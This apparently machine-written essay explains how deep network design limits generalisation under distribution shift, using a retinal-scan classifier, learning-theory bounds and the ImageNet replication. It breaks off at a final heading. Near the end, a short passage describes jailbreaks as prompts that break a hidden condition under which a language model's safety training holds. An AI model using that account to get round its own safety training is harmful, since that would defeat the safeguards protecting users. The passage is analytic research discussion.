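# Why the way deep neural networks are designed limits how reliably they generalise to real-world data

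## How deep networks are designed and what reliable generalisation means

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The first layer takes in raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph. Each later layer combines the numbers it receives from the one before, and the last layer gives an answer, such as the name of an animal. A training program sets the weights by running examples with known answers through the network and adjusting the weights a little at a time to make its answers less wrong. Engineers use these networks to read medical scans, steer cars, forecast the weather and write text and code.

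Generalisation is accuracy on cases that played no part in training. It matters because people already have the answers to the training examples. Many networks pass their developers' tests of generalisation but perform worse in use, and much research examines how much of that drop comes from their design. "Design" here means every choice from collecting the first data to deploying the system, including the network's architecture. It also includes later revisions, because engineers repeat this cycle many times.

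### One classifier through the cycle

One eye-scan system is a good example because its developers reported so many of their design choices. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It takes a three-dimensional scan of the retina and recommends one of four referrals, from "urgent" down to "observation only".

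The team began by collecting data, and its choices determined which examples the network could learn from. It gathered 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients whom doctors had referred to Moorfields with symptoms, all from one make of scanner. For another 877 scans, people outlined the tissues by hand in only about three of each scan's 128 slices, so the team could cover hundreds of scans for roughly the effort of outlining 21 in full.

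The next design choice is the architecture, meaning the layers, their connections and their size. The team used two networks in a row: one turns the scan into a map of tissue types, and the other turns the map into a referral. They also trained a single network to go straight from scan to referral, and its error rate was the same, 5.5%. They preferred the pair because a doctor can inspect the map and because a new scanner requires retraining only the first network, advantages that an accuracy score doesn't measure.

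Training involves a longer list of smaller choices. Engineers pick a loss (the formula that scores how wrong an answer is), an optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), settings such as the size of each adjustment, and a point at which to stop. A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The seed matters because, as *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Tassi and colleagues, 2021) points out, separate runs end in different networks, which can disagree markedly on single cases. De Fauw's team trained five copies of each network and combined their answers.

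Developers must also choose a metric for deciding which trained models to keep. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) lists this selection metric, along with the loss, among the design choices at the modelling stage. For example, the eye team tried a score that penalised errors more heavily when their clinical consequences were worse, and tuned the system's decisions to that score.

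The last stages are testing, deployment and revision. The system made 55 wrong referrals (5.5%) on 997 patients from outside the training data. The two best retina specialists, working from the same scans alone, got 6.7% and 6.8% wrong. To rehearse deployment, the team then tested the system on scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's device, and the error rate rose to 46.6%. They outlined 152 scans from the new device, retrained the first network, and brought the error rate down to 3.4%. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) includes the same kind of revision in its general process. Engineers return to the training or the data when a network fails its check, and they can use cases from operation in the next round.

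### The held-out test and its assumption

The 5.5% figure came from a held-out test. Engineers set aside some of their data before training, then run the finished network on it and count the mistakes. Because the network was not trained on these cases, it cannot score well by memorising them.

The test assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, meaning the same population of possible cases in the same proportions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls this assumption a contract. For the score to forecast performance in use, future cases must come from that distribution too. If they do, the sampling error for 55 errors in 997 cases is about 1.4 percentage points either way, and a larger test set reduces it. But even a million more scans from the first device would not have predicted the 46.6% on the second.

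Repeated use weakens the test even when the contract holds. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, says the method relies on the hope that the test set will act as a fresh sample for every model. The sample stops being fresh once engineers use scores on it to pick models. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), when $k$ models are chosen without reference to the $n$ test cases, the error in the estimates is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, but a simple strategy that exploits earlier scores can raise it to $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 100 models and 10,000 cases, ignoring constants, the error would rise from about 2 percentage points to 10. In practice, errors have been smaller than this worst case, and popular test sets have stayed useful through years of reuse.

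A held-out test is a decent guide to which candidate model to keep, but a much poorer guide to whether that model is good enough to deploy. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the ranking of image models on one dataset largely carries over to others, but their accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets.

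### Risk on two distributions

Some notation makes the gap exact. Call the training distribution $P$ and the deployment distribution $Q$. Let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a network $f$ is its expected loss, which here is simply its error rate over the whole population:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

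Nobody can compute either one, since nobody has the whole population. What engineers can compute is the training error $\hat{R}_P(f)$, the average loss over the examples they trained on. Adding and subtracting terms gives

$$R_Q(f) = \hat{R}_P(f) + [R_P(f) - \hat{R}_P(f)] + [R_Q(f) - R_P(f)].$$

Deployment error is the sum of training error, a sampling gap due to the finite training set, and a shift gap due to the difference between the training distribution $P$ and the deployment distribution $Q$. A test on held-out data from $P$ estimates the sum of the first two but gives no information about the shift gap.

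A hypothetical network is 97% accurate on images from camera A and 77% accurate on images from camera B. Its makers took 90% of their images with camera A and the rest with camera B, so its accuracy on their test set is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95%. At a clinic that takes 80% of its images with camera B and the rest with camera A, its accuracy is 0.2 × 97 + 0.8 × 77 = 81%. The network has not changed, and 95% was correct for the makers' mix of cameras, but the clinic uses a different mix.

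If the training error was 1%, the clinic's 19% error splits into 1 point of training error, 4 of sampling gap and 14 of shift gap. The shift gap is 14 points because camera B's share of images rose by 70 percentage points and the error rate is 20 points higher on its images (0.7 × 20 = 14). In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) also write $P$ and $Q$ as mixtures of the same groups with different weights. The clinic can reduce the shift gap by changing its cameras, or the makers can reduce it by raising accuracy on camera B. More data in the old proportions would help the clinic only to the extent that it raised accuracy on camera B.

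A shift gap can come from harder data as well as from a fault in the network. Camera B may take worse pictures, so that any network, however trained, would do worse on them. Koh and colleagues give the example of spotting heads of wheat, which are harder to tell apart where farmers plant more densely. To control for this, they train a second network with some data from $Q$ and compare the two on the same test cases from $Q$. On the wheat images the second network scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so at least about 14 points of the gap came from the mismatch between training and test data, not from difficult fields. The eye team's retraining works as the same kind of control. After retraining, the network erred on 3.4% of scans from the new device, so the scans were not too poor to classify.

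### What can shift

Researchers sort shifts by which part of the distribution moves. The usual notation writes $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct answer.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes while the rule linking inputs to answers, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. What counts as a pedestrian does not change, but accuracy falls because the network only approximates the rule, and approximates it best where it had training data. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) states that a predictor carries over between different patient populations if the training data cover the range of new cases and the model is not too simple.

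In label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but cases with a given label look the same as before. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a disease that is more common at some hospitals than others but causes the same symptoms everywhere. Suppose a network correctly identifies 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. Its accuracy is 90% whatever the disease rate, but the share of flagged patients who are actually sick falls from 90% where half of patients are sick to about 16% where 2% are.

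The proportions of groups in the data can also change, as with the two cameras. Researchers call this subpopulation shift. Koh and colleagues found a version of it in satellite images in 2020, where a network correctly classified land use in 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa.

The worst case is concept shift, in which the rule linking inputs to labels changes. For example, two health centres may grade the same image differently because they follow different scales. Even a network that has learned one centre's scale perfectly will then grade such images wrongly at the other, and someone has to relabel the data.

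Shifts between training data and real-world data usually involve several changes at once. *Causality matters in medical imaging* describes a brain-tumour model that is trained on sharp research scans of mostly older patients, then used on scans from ordinary clinical scanners and patients in a different age range. Image quality, anatomy and the mix of tumours all change together. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that large general-purpose models still occasionally make unacceptable errors under shift.

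### Inductive bias and shortcuts

Many functions fit the same finite training set, and a network's inductive bias favours some of them over others. Gawlikowski and colleagues use the term for the assumptions about the problem that the network's design and training introduce. For instance, an image network that applies the same small filter at every position builds in the assumption that a cat in the corner looks like a cat in the middle. A network could not generalise without some such bias, so bias is a problem only when it suits $P$ but not $Q$.

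Networks typically fail to generalise because they rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Zhao's toy model has two features, a core feature that determines the answer everywhere and a shortcut whose probability of agreeing with the answer varies by place. For example, technicians at one clinic might put a small mark on scans they think are urgent, and the mark might be right 98% of the time. A network that reads only the mark would score 98% on the held-out test, because the test scans are marked in the same way. At a clinic where the mark is right 60% of the time, the same network would score 60%.

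In the first clinic's data, only the 2% of scans where the shortcut fails show that it is unstable, and a mark is much easier to learn to detect than a disease. Data from several clinics with different habits would expose the shortcut. Chance in training can also decide which feature a network uses, so the same design can produce many networks that have equal test scores but behave differently on other data. This is called underspecification.

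### Why average accuracy is not reliability

For engineers, reliability is how dependably a system performs across all the conditions it meets, including rare ones. Rare conditions have little effect on average accuracy. If a dangerous condition occurs in one case in 200 and the network misses it every time, average accuracy drops by only half a percentage point. Koh and colleagues reported a real example in 2020. A network that flagged toxic online comments was right 92.2% of the time overall, but only 56.0% of the time on the demographic group where it did worst. The overall figure did not reveal this gap. The size of the gap is not typical, since they chose datasets where performance dropped sharply and found other real shifts that did little harm.

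Better tests therefore report groups separately, or hold out whole groups. *CFC26* (2026), a benchmark for counting fish by sonar, keeps entire rivers out of training and scores networks on those, next to a conventional test on familiar rivers. For someone about to install a counter on a new river, the first number is the relevant one. (Researchers who compare many models this way also ask whether any beats what its ordinary test score would predict, which they call effective robustness.)

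Reliability also depends on whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. If those probabilities are accurate, a network that makes mistakes can still be useful, because its users can send doubtful cases to a person. A network is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose the two-camera network reports 95% confidence on every image. On its makers' test set, it looks perfectly calibrated on average. At the clinic, it is overconfident by 14 percentage points, and a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would not send any.

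This sort of failure has a structural cause. A network's usual output stage converts scores into probabilities that must add up to one over the classes it was trained on. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog network that is shown a bird but has no "neither" option. They also note that deeper networks tend to be more overconfident. Engineers can still design systems to reveal uncertainty. When De Fauw and colleagues fed in scans from the unfamiliar device, their five copies of the first network produced five very different tissue maps, and that disagreement was a usable warning.

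### Which step does an error come from?

Gawlikowski and colleagues trace errors back to the steps of design. They name five sources, which map onto the cycle like this:

| Step | Source of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Variability of the real world | Plants look different after rain and after drought |
| Measuring and labelling | Noise and mistakes in the record | A blurred image, or a city with the label "forest" |
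| Choosing an architecture | Unsuitable structure | Too few weights to fit the data, or so many that the network memorises it |
| Training | Settings and chance | Two seeds lead to two different networks |
| Use after deployment | Inputs from outside the task | A bird for the cat-and-dog network |

They call these the most vital sources and do not rank them. The rows also overlap, since wrong labels and thin coverage of some conditions both affect the network during training. The table has no row for testing. A poor test adds no error to a network, but it lets a bad network reach the clinic, where the effect is much the same.

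In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, a draft they later replaced, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) split a network's distance from the best possible predictor into parts due to the architecture, the training procedure and the data. They argue that the architecture's part is usually negligible in large networks, because these can approximate almost any function. Their framework draws every case from a single distribution, so this result does not cover deployment, and an architecture that can represent the right function may still steer training towards a shortcut.

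Dividing up the shift gap is harder. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) expresses the difference between benchmark and deployment performance as a sum, with one term for each assumption that might fail, and notes that the terms depend on the order in which the assumptions are relaxed. The same holds for steps of the design cycle. Suppose that adding more camera B images raises accuracy at the clinic by five points, enlarging the network alone adds nothing, and making both changes adds ten. An engineer who enlarges the network first will credit the data with all ten points, while one who adds the data first will credit each change with five.

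## What learning theory says about the limits of each step

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when success on training examples guarantees success on new ones. Two gaps separate a network's training error from its error in use, the sampling gap and the shift gap. Theorists have had guarantees for the sampling gap since the 1980s, but these are too weak to explain why deep networks work. For the shift gap, they have proved that no guarantee is possible without assuming some relation between the training distribution $P$ and the deployment distribution $Q$.

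### The classical guarantee

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain the classical theory with an example about mangoes. A shopper wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango is good. Each mango is a point in a square with colour on one axis and softness on the other, and one simple kind of rule is a straight line with the good mangoes on one side. The question is how much the shopper can trust a line on the next mango if it has correctly sorted every mango tasted so far.

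The VC dimension of a class of rules, named after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how flexible the class is. A class "shatters" a set of points if, however someone labels the points good or bad, at least one rule in the class reproduces the labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines can shatter some sets of three points in a plane but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

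In 1989 Blumer and three co-authors turned the VC dimension into a sample size. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate the result. Let $H$ be the class of rules, $m$ the number of training examples and $C$ a fixed constant. If

$$m \ge \frac{C \cdot \mathrm{VCdim}(H)}{\epsilon} \log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in $H$ that gets all $m$ training examples right has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on new cases. For straight lines with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, and ignoring $C$, the shopper needs to taste about 360 mangoes.

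The guarantee holds for any distribution of mangoes, but the tasted and future mangoes must be drawn independently from the same distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. A shopper who learns at one market and buys at another has no guarantee. The theorem also requires that some rule in the class classifies every mango correctly.

Related theorems drop that last requirement and guarantee only that error on new cases will be close to training error, which may itself be high. If the good mangoes are the ones of medium softness, no straight line sorts them well, and the shopper will find this out during training. A richer class might contain a better rule, but the shopper would need more mangoes to identify it. Engineers face the same trade-off when they choose an architecture, because the architecture determines the class $H$, which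 is the set of all functions that some setting of the weights can produce.

### Networks can memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how flexible image networks are. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks on it without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network got 100% of the random training labels right but scored 9.8% on test images, no better than chance.

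With the true labels, the same network also got 100% on the training set, but its test accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 10% after training on random labels. Only the labels differed between the two runs, so any guarantee that depends just on the architecture, the training settings and the number of examples has to hold for both, and can't be better than chance. Even on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

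Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ examples, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, this comes to 103,072 weights, and their Inception network had 16 times as many.

The architecture still matters. In the same experiments, a plain network with three layers of 512 units also fitted the true training labels perfectly, but it scored only 52.4% on the test set. That was 33 points worse than the Inception network, which had about as many weights (1.6 million against 1.7 million). A theory based on the number of weights cannot explain that difference. It more likely comes from inductive bias, as Inception's small filters suit photographs. Regularisers, training techniques meant to discourage memorisation, made less difference. Random cropping and a penalty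 on large weights together raised Inception's test score by about three points.

Theorists have since made some progress, computing better-than-trivial bounds for certain networks, including large language models in 2024. But in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) still consider it unclear whether such explanations apply to practical networks.

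Engineers can avoid this problem by testing the finished network on held-out data. The network is a single rule, so if nobody used the test data to choose it, the flexibility of the class it came from doesn't make the test less reliable. However, the test estimates the network's error only on $P$, the distribution the test data came from.

### A bound for a shifted distribution

The standard bounds for the case where $P$ and $Q$ differ come from Ben-David et al. (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, and an earlier paper from 2006. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, of a course at Columbia University, gives one version. Suppose $\hat f$ is the network in $H$ with the lowest error on $n$ training examples from $P$. Write $g_P(x)$ and $g_Q(x)$ for the correct answers to input $x$ under the two distributions. Then, with high probability,

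$$R_Q(\hat f) \le \min_{f\in H} R_P(f) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(H)}{n}} + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}|g_P(x)-g_Q(x)| + d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

The minimum is the lowest error on $P$ that any network with this architecture could reach. The square root accounts for the training set being finite. The expectation measures how often the correct answer to the same input changes between $P$ and $Q$, so it is zero unless there is concept shift. The last term, the total variation distance, compares only the inputs. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one set of inputs, and it ranges from 0 for identical input distributions to 1 for those that do not overlap.

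The two-camera network from the previous section shows how loose this bound is. Its error on its makers' distribution was 5%, which can replace the first two terms. The correct answers don't change between cameras, so the third term is zero. Camera B's share of the images rises from 10% to 80%, so if the images reveal which camera took them, the total variation distance is 0.7. The bound on the clinic's error is therefore 75%, while the actual error was 19%.

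The bound is so high because it has to cover the worst possible network, one that is wrong on every extra camera B image and right on every camera A image that these replaced. The real network was only 20 points worse on camera B. Ben-David et al. also give a finer bound, which replaces total variation with a discrepancy that counts only the differences networks in $H$ can detect. Even so, Aaronson and colleagues think the condition for a useful bound is too strong and that real problems virtually never meet it.

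### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Could a cleverer method give a better guarantee? Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that there are limits to what any method can do. They considered a learner with labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled examples from $Q$, and three assumptions that might help:

- the inputs from $P$ and $Q$ are similar;
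- some classifier in the class has low error on both;
- the correct answer to each input is the same under both (covariate shift).

If either of the first two assumptions fails, the remaining ones are not enough to guarantee success. In particular, covariate shift, which engineers often assume, is not enough on its own.

Suppose all the labelled images come from camera A, and camera B's images look nothing like them. Now imagine two worlds with identical camera A data but opposite labels for camera B, so that every camera B image that indicates disease in one world indicates health in the other. A training procedure receives the same data in both worlds, so it returns the same network. Each answer that network gives about a camera B image is right in one world and wrong in the other, so in at least one world it is wrong about camera B images at least half the time.

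When engineers have unlabelled images from a clinic, a popular remedy is to give more weight to the training images that resemble them. According to the same paper, this reweighting can greatly improve the network on one task and severely harm it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in all the available data.

The theorems don't apply once engineers have labelled examples from $Q$, which the eye-scan team used to adapt its system to the new device. Ben-David et al. worked out how to weight a small labelled sample from $Q$ against a large one from $P$, depending on the sample sizes, the class and how far apart the distributions are. Unlabelled data can also help if the distributions are suitably related. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings where most of the sample can be unlabelled examples from $Q$, though the total needed grows without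 limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

### The red pixel

The impossibility results rely on shifts that could matter, but many shifts obviously shouldn't affect a network's predictions. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using training images whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, and is then tested on an image whose top-left pixel is yellow. Nobody expects this change to cause trouble, but existing theory doesn't explain why it wouldn't.

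Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 for a red corner and 1 for a yellow one. The intended rule is $x$. Another candidate is the exclusive-or, $x \oplus y$, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. On the training images $y$ is always 0, so $x \oplus y$ equals $x$. On images with a yellow corner, $x \oplus y$ labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat. A network can represent either rule about equally easily, so this is a small example of underspecification. The shift bound gives no useful guarantee here, because no new image has a red corner and the total variation distance is therefore 1.

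The classical guarantee doesn't favour $x$ either, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with a short textbook argument. They start with any class of rules and combine each rule, by exclusive-or, with the same fixed rule, such as the colour of the corner pixel. The labellings that the old and new classes can produce correspond one-to-one, so the VC dimension stays the same. The new class therefore has the same sample-size guarantee, even though each of its rules flips its output when the corner pixel turns yellow.

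Aaronson and colleagues' solution is to restrict attention to sparse rules, which depend on only a few features of the input. Suppose each input has $n$ features, and the true rule $f$ depends on at most $k$ of them. Let $H_k$ be the class of rules available on any $k$ features. If the number of training examples is

$$m \ge C\,\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(H_k) + k\log n}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon},$$

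then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $h$ that uses at most $k$ features and fits all the training data has error of at most $\epsilon$. This holds on $P$ and also on every $Q$ that matches $P$ on the features that $f$ or $h$ uses. On all other features, $Q$ can be as different as it likes.

The term $k\log n$ comes from not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is small. With 3,072 features and $k=10$ it is about 80, and doubling the number of features adds only about 7. The proof is short. Whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features that $h$ or $f$ uses. If those features have the same joint distribution under $P$ and $Q$, disagreement is equally likely under both, and the classical theorem limits it under $P$.

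The guarantee can fail even when the training and deployment distributions match on every feature the true rule uses, because the learned rule may use other features. In the exclusive-or example, the true rule uses only whether the image shows a cat or a dog, but $x \oplus y$ also uses the corner pixel. If the proportion of cats and dogs stays the same in deployment but the distribution of the corner pixel changes, $x \oplus y$ is still wrong about every yellow-cornered image. So whether a network is safe under a given shift depends partly on what it learned, and two networks that fit the same data can be safe under different shifts.

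Another of their theorems requires only that anything reasonably common under $Q$ was not too rare under $P$, so the match need not be exact. The two-camera network meets this condition. Camera B's images are eight times as common at the clinic as in the makers' data, and no kind of image increases by a larger factor, so the clinic's error can be at most eight times 5%, or 40%. This limit is still about twice the true error, but much better than 75%. Including even a small share of data from each condition helps a lot, because if the makers had used no camera B images, the ratio would be infinite and there would be no guarantee.

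It is less clear how far this applies to deep networks. A typical image network uses every pixel to some extent, so the theorem requires whole images to have the same distribution. Aaronson and colleagues extend the result to rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of the inputs. This is closer to how a network's first layer works, but applying the result would still require showing that a trained network is such a rule.

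They also ran an experiment, though with logistic regression, a much simpler method than a deep network. They trained models on 2024 census data from Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on Texans. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 columns of data each model used. With about 102 columns, accuracy was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 702 columns, it was 87.6% in California and 77.3% in Texas. An engineer with only Californian data would have seen no reason to prefer the model with fewer columns. The models that used more columns relied on ones whose distributions differed more between the states. This fits the theory, but the experiment compared columns one at a time, while the theorem concerns their joint distribution.

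### Does a preference for simple rules help?

Sparsity is one form of simplicity, and a broader claim is that networks generalise because training favours simple solutions. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*. They trained an image generator on pictures of circles that varied in size, colour and background, using four of the eight possible combinations. The generator could then draw the other four correctly.

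To study generalisation, researchers trained a small network to copy three numbers from input to output. The training examples lay near four corners of a cube, but the network also copied correctly near the other four. The researchers then trained more than a hundred other networks to copy correctly near the first four corners but give wrong outputs near the rest. These networks consistently had larger weights, measured by the sum of their squares, than the network that generalised.

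The theorem assumes that the true rule is the simplest of all the rules that fit $P$ perfectly. Under this assumption, a training procedure that penalises complexity finds the true rule. If the true rule is simpler than every rival by a fixed margin, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ examples. If rivals can come arbitrarily close in simplicity, the error may shrink more slowly. In one such case the rate is $n^{-2/3}$, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data instead of 10 times.

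The conclusion therefore depends on whether the true rule is the simplest. The experiment is weak evidence for that because none of the rival networks used a simple shortcut. Each had to copy in one region and do something else in another, and a rule with an exception is usually more complex than the rule alone.

In 2020 Shah and co-authors argued the opposite, that a preference for simple solutions harms generalisation. This could happen in the clinic where technicians mark urgent scans. If the mark were always right in the training data, a rule that reads the mark would fit perfectly using a single feature, while a rule that recognises the disease would need many. A procedure that favours simplicity would then choose the mark, and a stronger preference for simplicity would make this mistake more likely. Ge and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this, because its assumption doesn't hold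 in the clinic.

A preference for simplicity helps when the true rule is simpler than the shortcuts and hurts when a shortcut is simpler. Mathematics alone can't settle which is more common. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related criticism of recent explanations of deep learning, which rely on the simplicity of one trained network, such as its small weights. The classical theorems link generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of rules, and no theorem links it to the simplicity of a single network in this sense. Calling small weights "simple" therefore presents an assumption about the world as an application of Occam's razor.

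### Is a shortcut the algorithm's fault?

A network may learn a shortcut because the training algorithm missed something in the data, or because the shortcut was the best inference available. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss this for a classifier that tells water birds from land birds by whether the background contains water.

According to the No Free Lunch theorems, no method beats chance on average over all possible problems. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, and it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit these observations. Exactly one in 19 of them returns 0 for 0, as most people would guess, and the same share returns any other given number. Past experience with similar problems doesn't remove the difficulty, because expecting the next problem to resemble earlier ones is itself an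 inductive bias.

Their proposed benchmark is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that averages the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. In their version, the programs can also use any background information the observer has. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains extra information about the data. If this ideal predictor would avoid the water shortcut, a better general-purpose algorithm might avoid it too. Otherwise, the algorithm is not at fault, and engineers need to supply more data or build in what they know about birds.

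Nobody can run this test, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. The theorem also applies only to predicted probabilities, not to counts of wrong answers. But the distinction is still useful. If every water bird in the training set is on water, nothing in the images shows that the bird matters and the background doesn't. If a few are on land, the images contain some evidence of this, and algorithms can differ in how well they use it. The eye-scan team's retraining fits the first case better, since the same design worked once it had scans from the new device, though another procedure might have coped with the original scans alone.

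The same ambiguity affects language models. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the safe responses used to train a model fit the rules "always safe" and "safe while some condition holds, dangerous otherwise" equally well, provided that the condition held throughout training. They suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, break such a condition.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

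If a network can't be right about unfamiliar inputs, a system could instead detect them and pass them to a person, but detection has limits too. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies a detector trained only on familiar examples. In this setting, no algorithm can learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs in every case, even if the two never overlap, because any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many boundaries.

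Detection becomes possible if a gap of at least some fixed size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Detection is also possible without such a gap if the two kinds of input never overlap and the probability density of either one varies smoothly enough. A bird shown to a cat-and-dog network may well meet the gap condition, but scans from a slightly different scanner may not.

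### Which step each result limits

| Step | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Impossibility theorems | Without labels from $Q$, success there depends on assumptions about how $P$ and $Q$ are related |
| Choosing an architecture | Classical guarantee and random labels | Large networks are too flexible for the guarantee to be useful |
| Training | No Free Lunch and the exclusive-or rule | Fitting the data doesn't determine which rule the network learns |
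| Testing | Bound for a shifted distribution | A held-out score covers $P$, and the remaining terms depend on $Q$ |
| Deploying | Detection theorems | That familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap is not enough; a detector needs a further assumption, such as a gap between them |
| Revising | Weighting labelled data from $Q$ | The impossibility theorems no longer apply, but someone has to label the data |

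These are limits on what anyone can guarantee, and real networks often do much better. The classical theorem has to hold for every distribution and for every rule in the class that fits the data, including rules that training would never reach. If the Inception network's VC dimension is about equal to its number of weights, the formula requires nearly 200 million images for 5% error with 95% confidence on a two-category version of CIFAR-10, again ignoring the constant. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, yet networks do well on it.

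Another problem with the bounds for shifted distributions is that engineers usually can't calculate them. They can't know how often the correct answers change between $P$ and $Q$ without labels from $Q$, and nobody has a list of the features that the true rule for a disease depends on. Engineers who do have labelled cases from $Q$ can test the network on them instead. With 1,000 labelled images from the clinic, they could measure the two-camera network's 19% error to within about 2.4 percentage points, without assuming anything about how the clinic's images differ from the training data.

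## Testing finished models on newly collected data

Engineers pick a network by its held-out score, but they can't determine from learning theory whether the network with the best score will also do best on data from other sources. Researchers can check this directly by running many finished models on a newly collected test set and comparing each model's accuracy on the old and new tests.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

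In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested finished models on a new ImageNet test set. They followed the original collection process as closely as they could so that the new set would match the old one.

The team collected photographs uploaded to Flickr, the same website as the originals, at around the same time. Paid online workers then looked at grids of 48 photographs and picked those showing a named object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each photograph. The share who picked it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how recognisable the object is. The grids also contained photographs from the old test, so the team could estimate selection frequencies for both sets and match them. The new test has ten photographs for each of the 1,000 categories.

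Every model lost accuracy, typically 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking barely changed, and a straight line predicts the new scores well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

An engineer who used the old test to choose a model would have chosen well but overestimated its accuracy on the new data by about 11 points.

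Chance can't explain the drop, because the sampling error on 10,000 photographs is at most about one point. Researchers had also been tuning their models on the old test for almost ten years, which could have inflated the old scores. But later models gained 1.11 points on the new test for every point they gained on the old one, and they should have gained less than one if tuning were the cause. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this check would miss overfitting that lowered every model's score on the new test by the same amount, but they think small differences in how people selected the photographs are a more likely cause.

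To measure how image selection affects accuracy, they drew three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. Compared with the old test, accuracy was 11.8 points lower when the average selection frequency was 0.73, 3.2 points lower at 0.85, and 2.1 points higher at 0.93. This detail of data cleaning therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst of the convolutional networks they tested that outperformed AlexNet.

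A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching and explained it with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, the kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones but are still fair. In the same way, some Flickr photographs had high selection frequencies by luck and were harder than the ImageNet photographs they were matched with.

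Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers, and the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for the bias, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from harder photographs, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it first seemed that networks fail merely because data are newly collected.

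### Accuracy on the line

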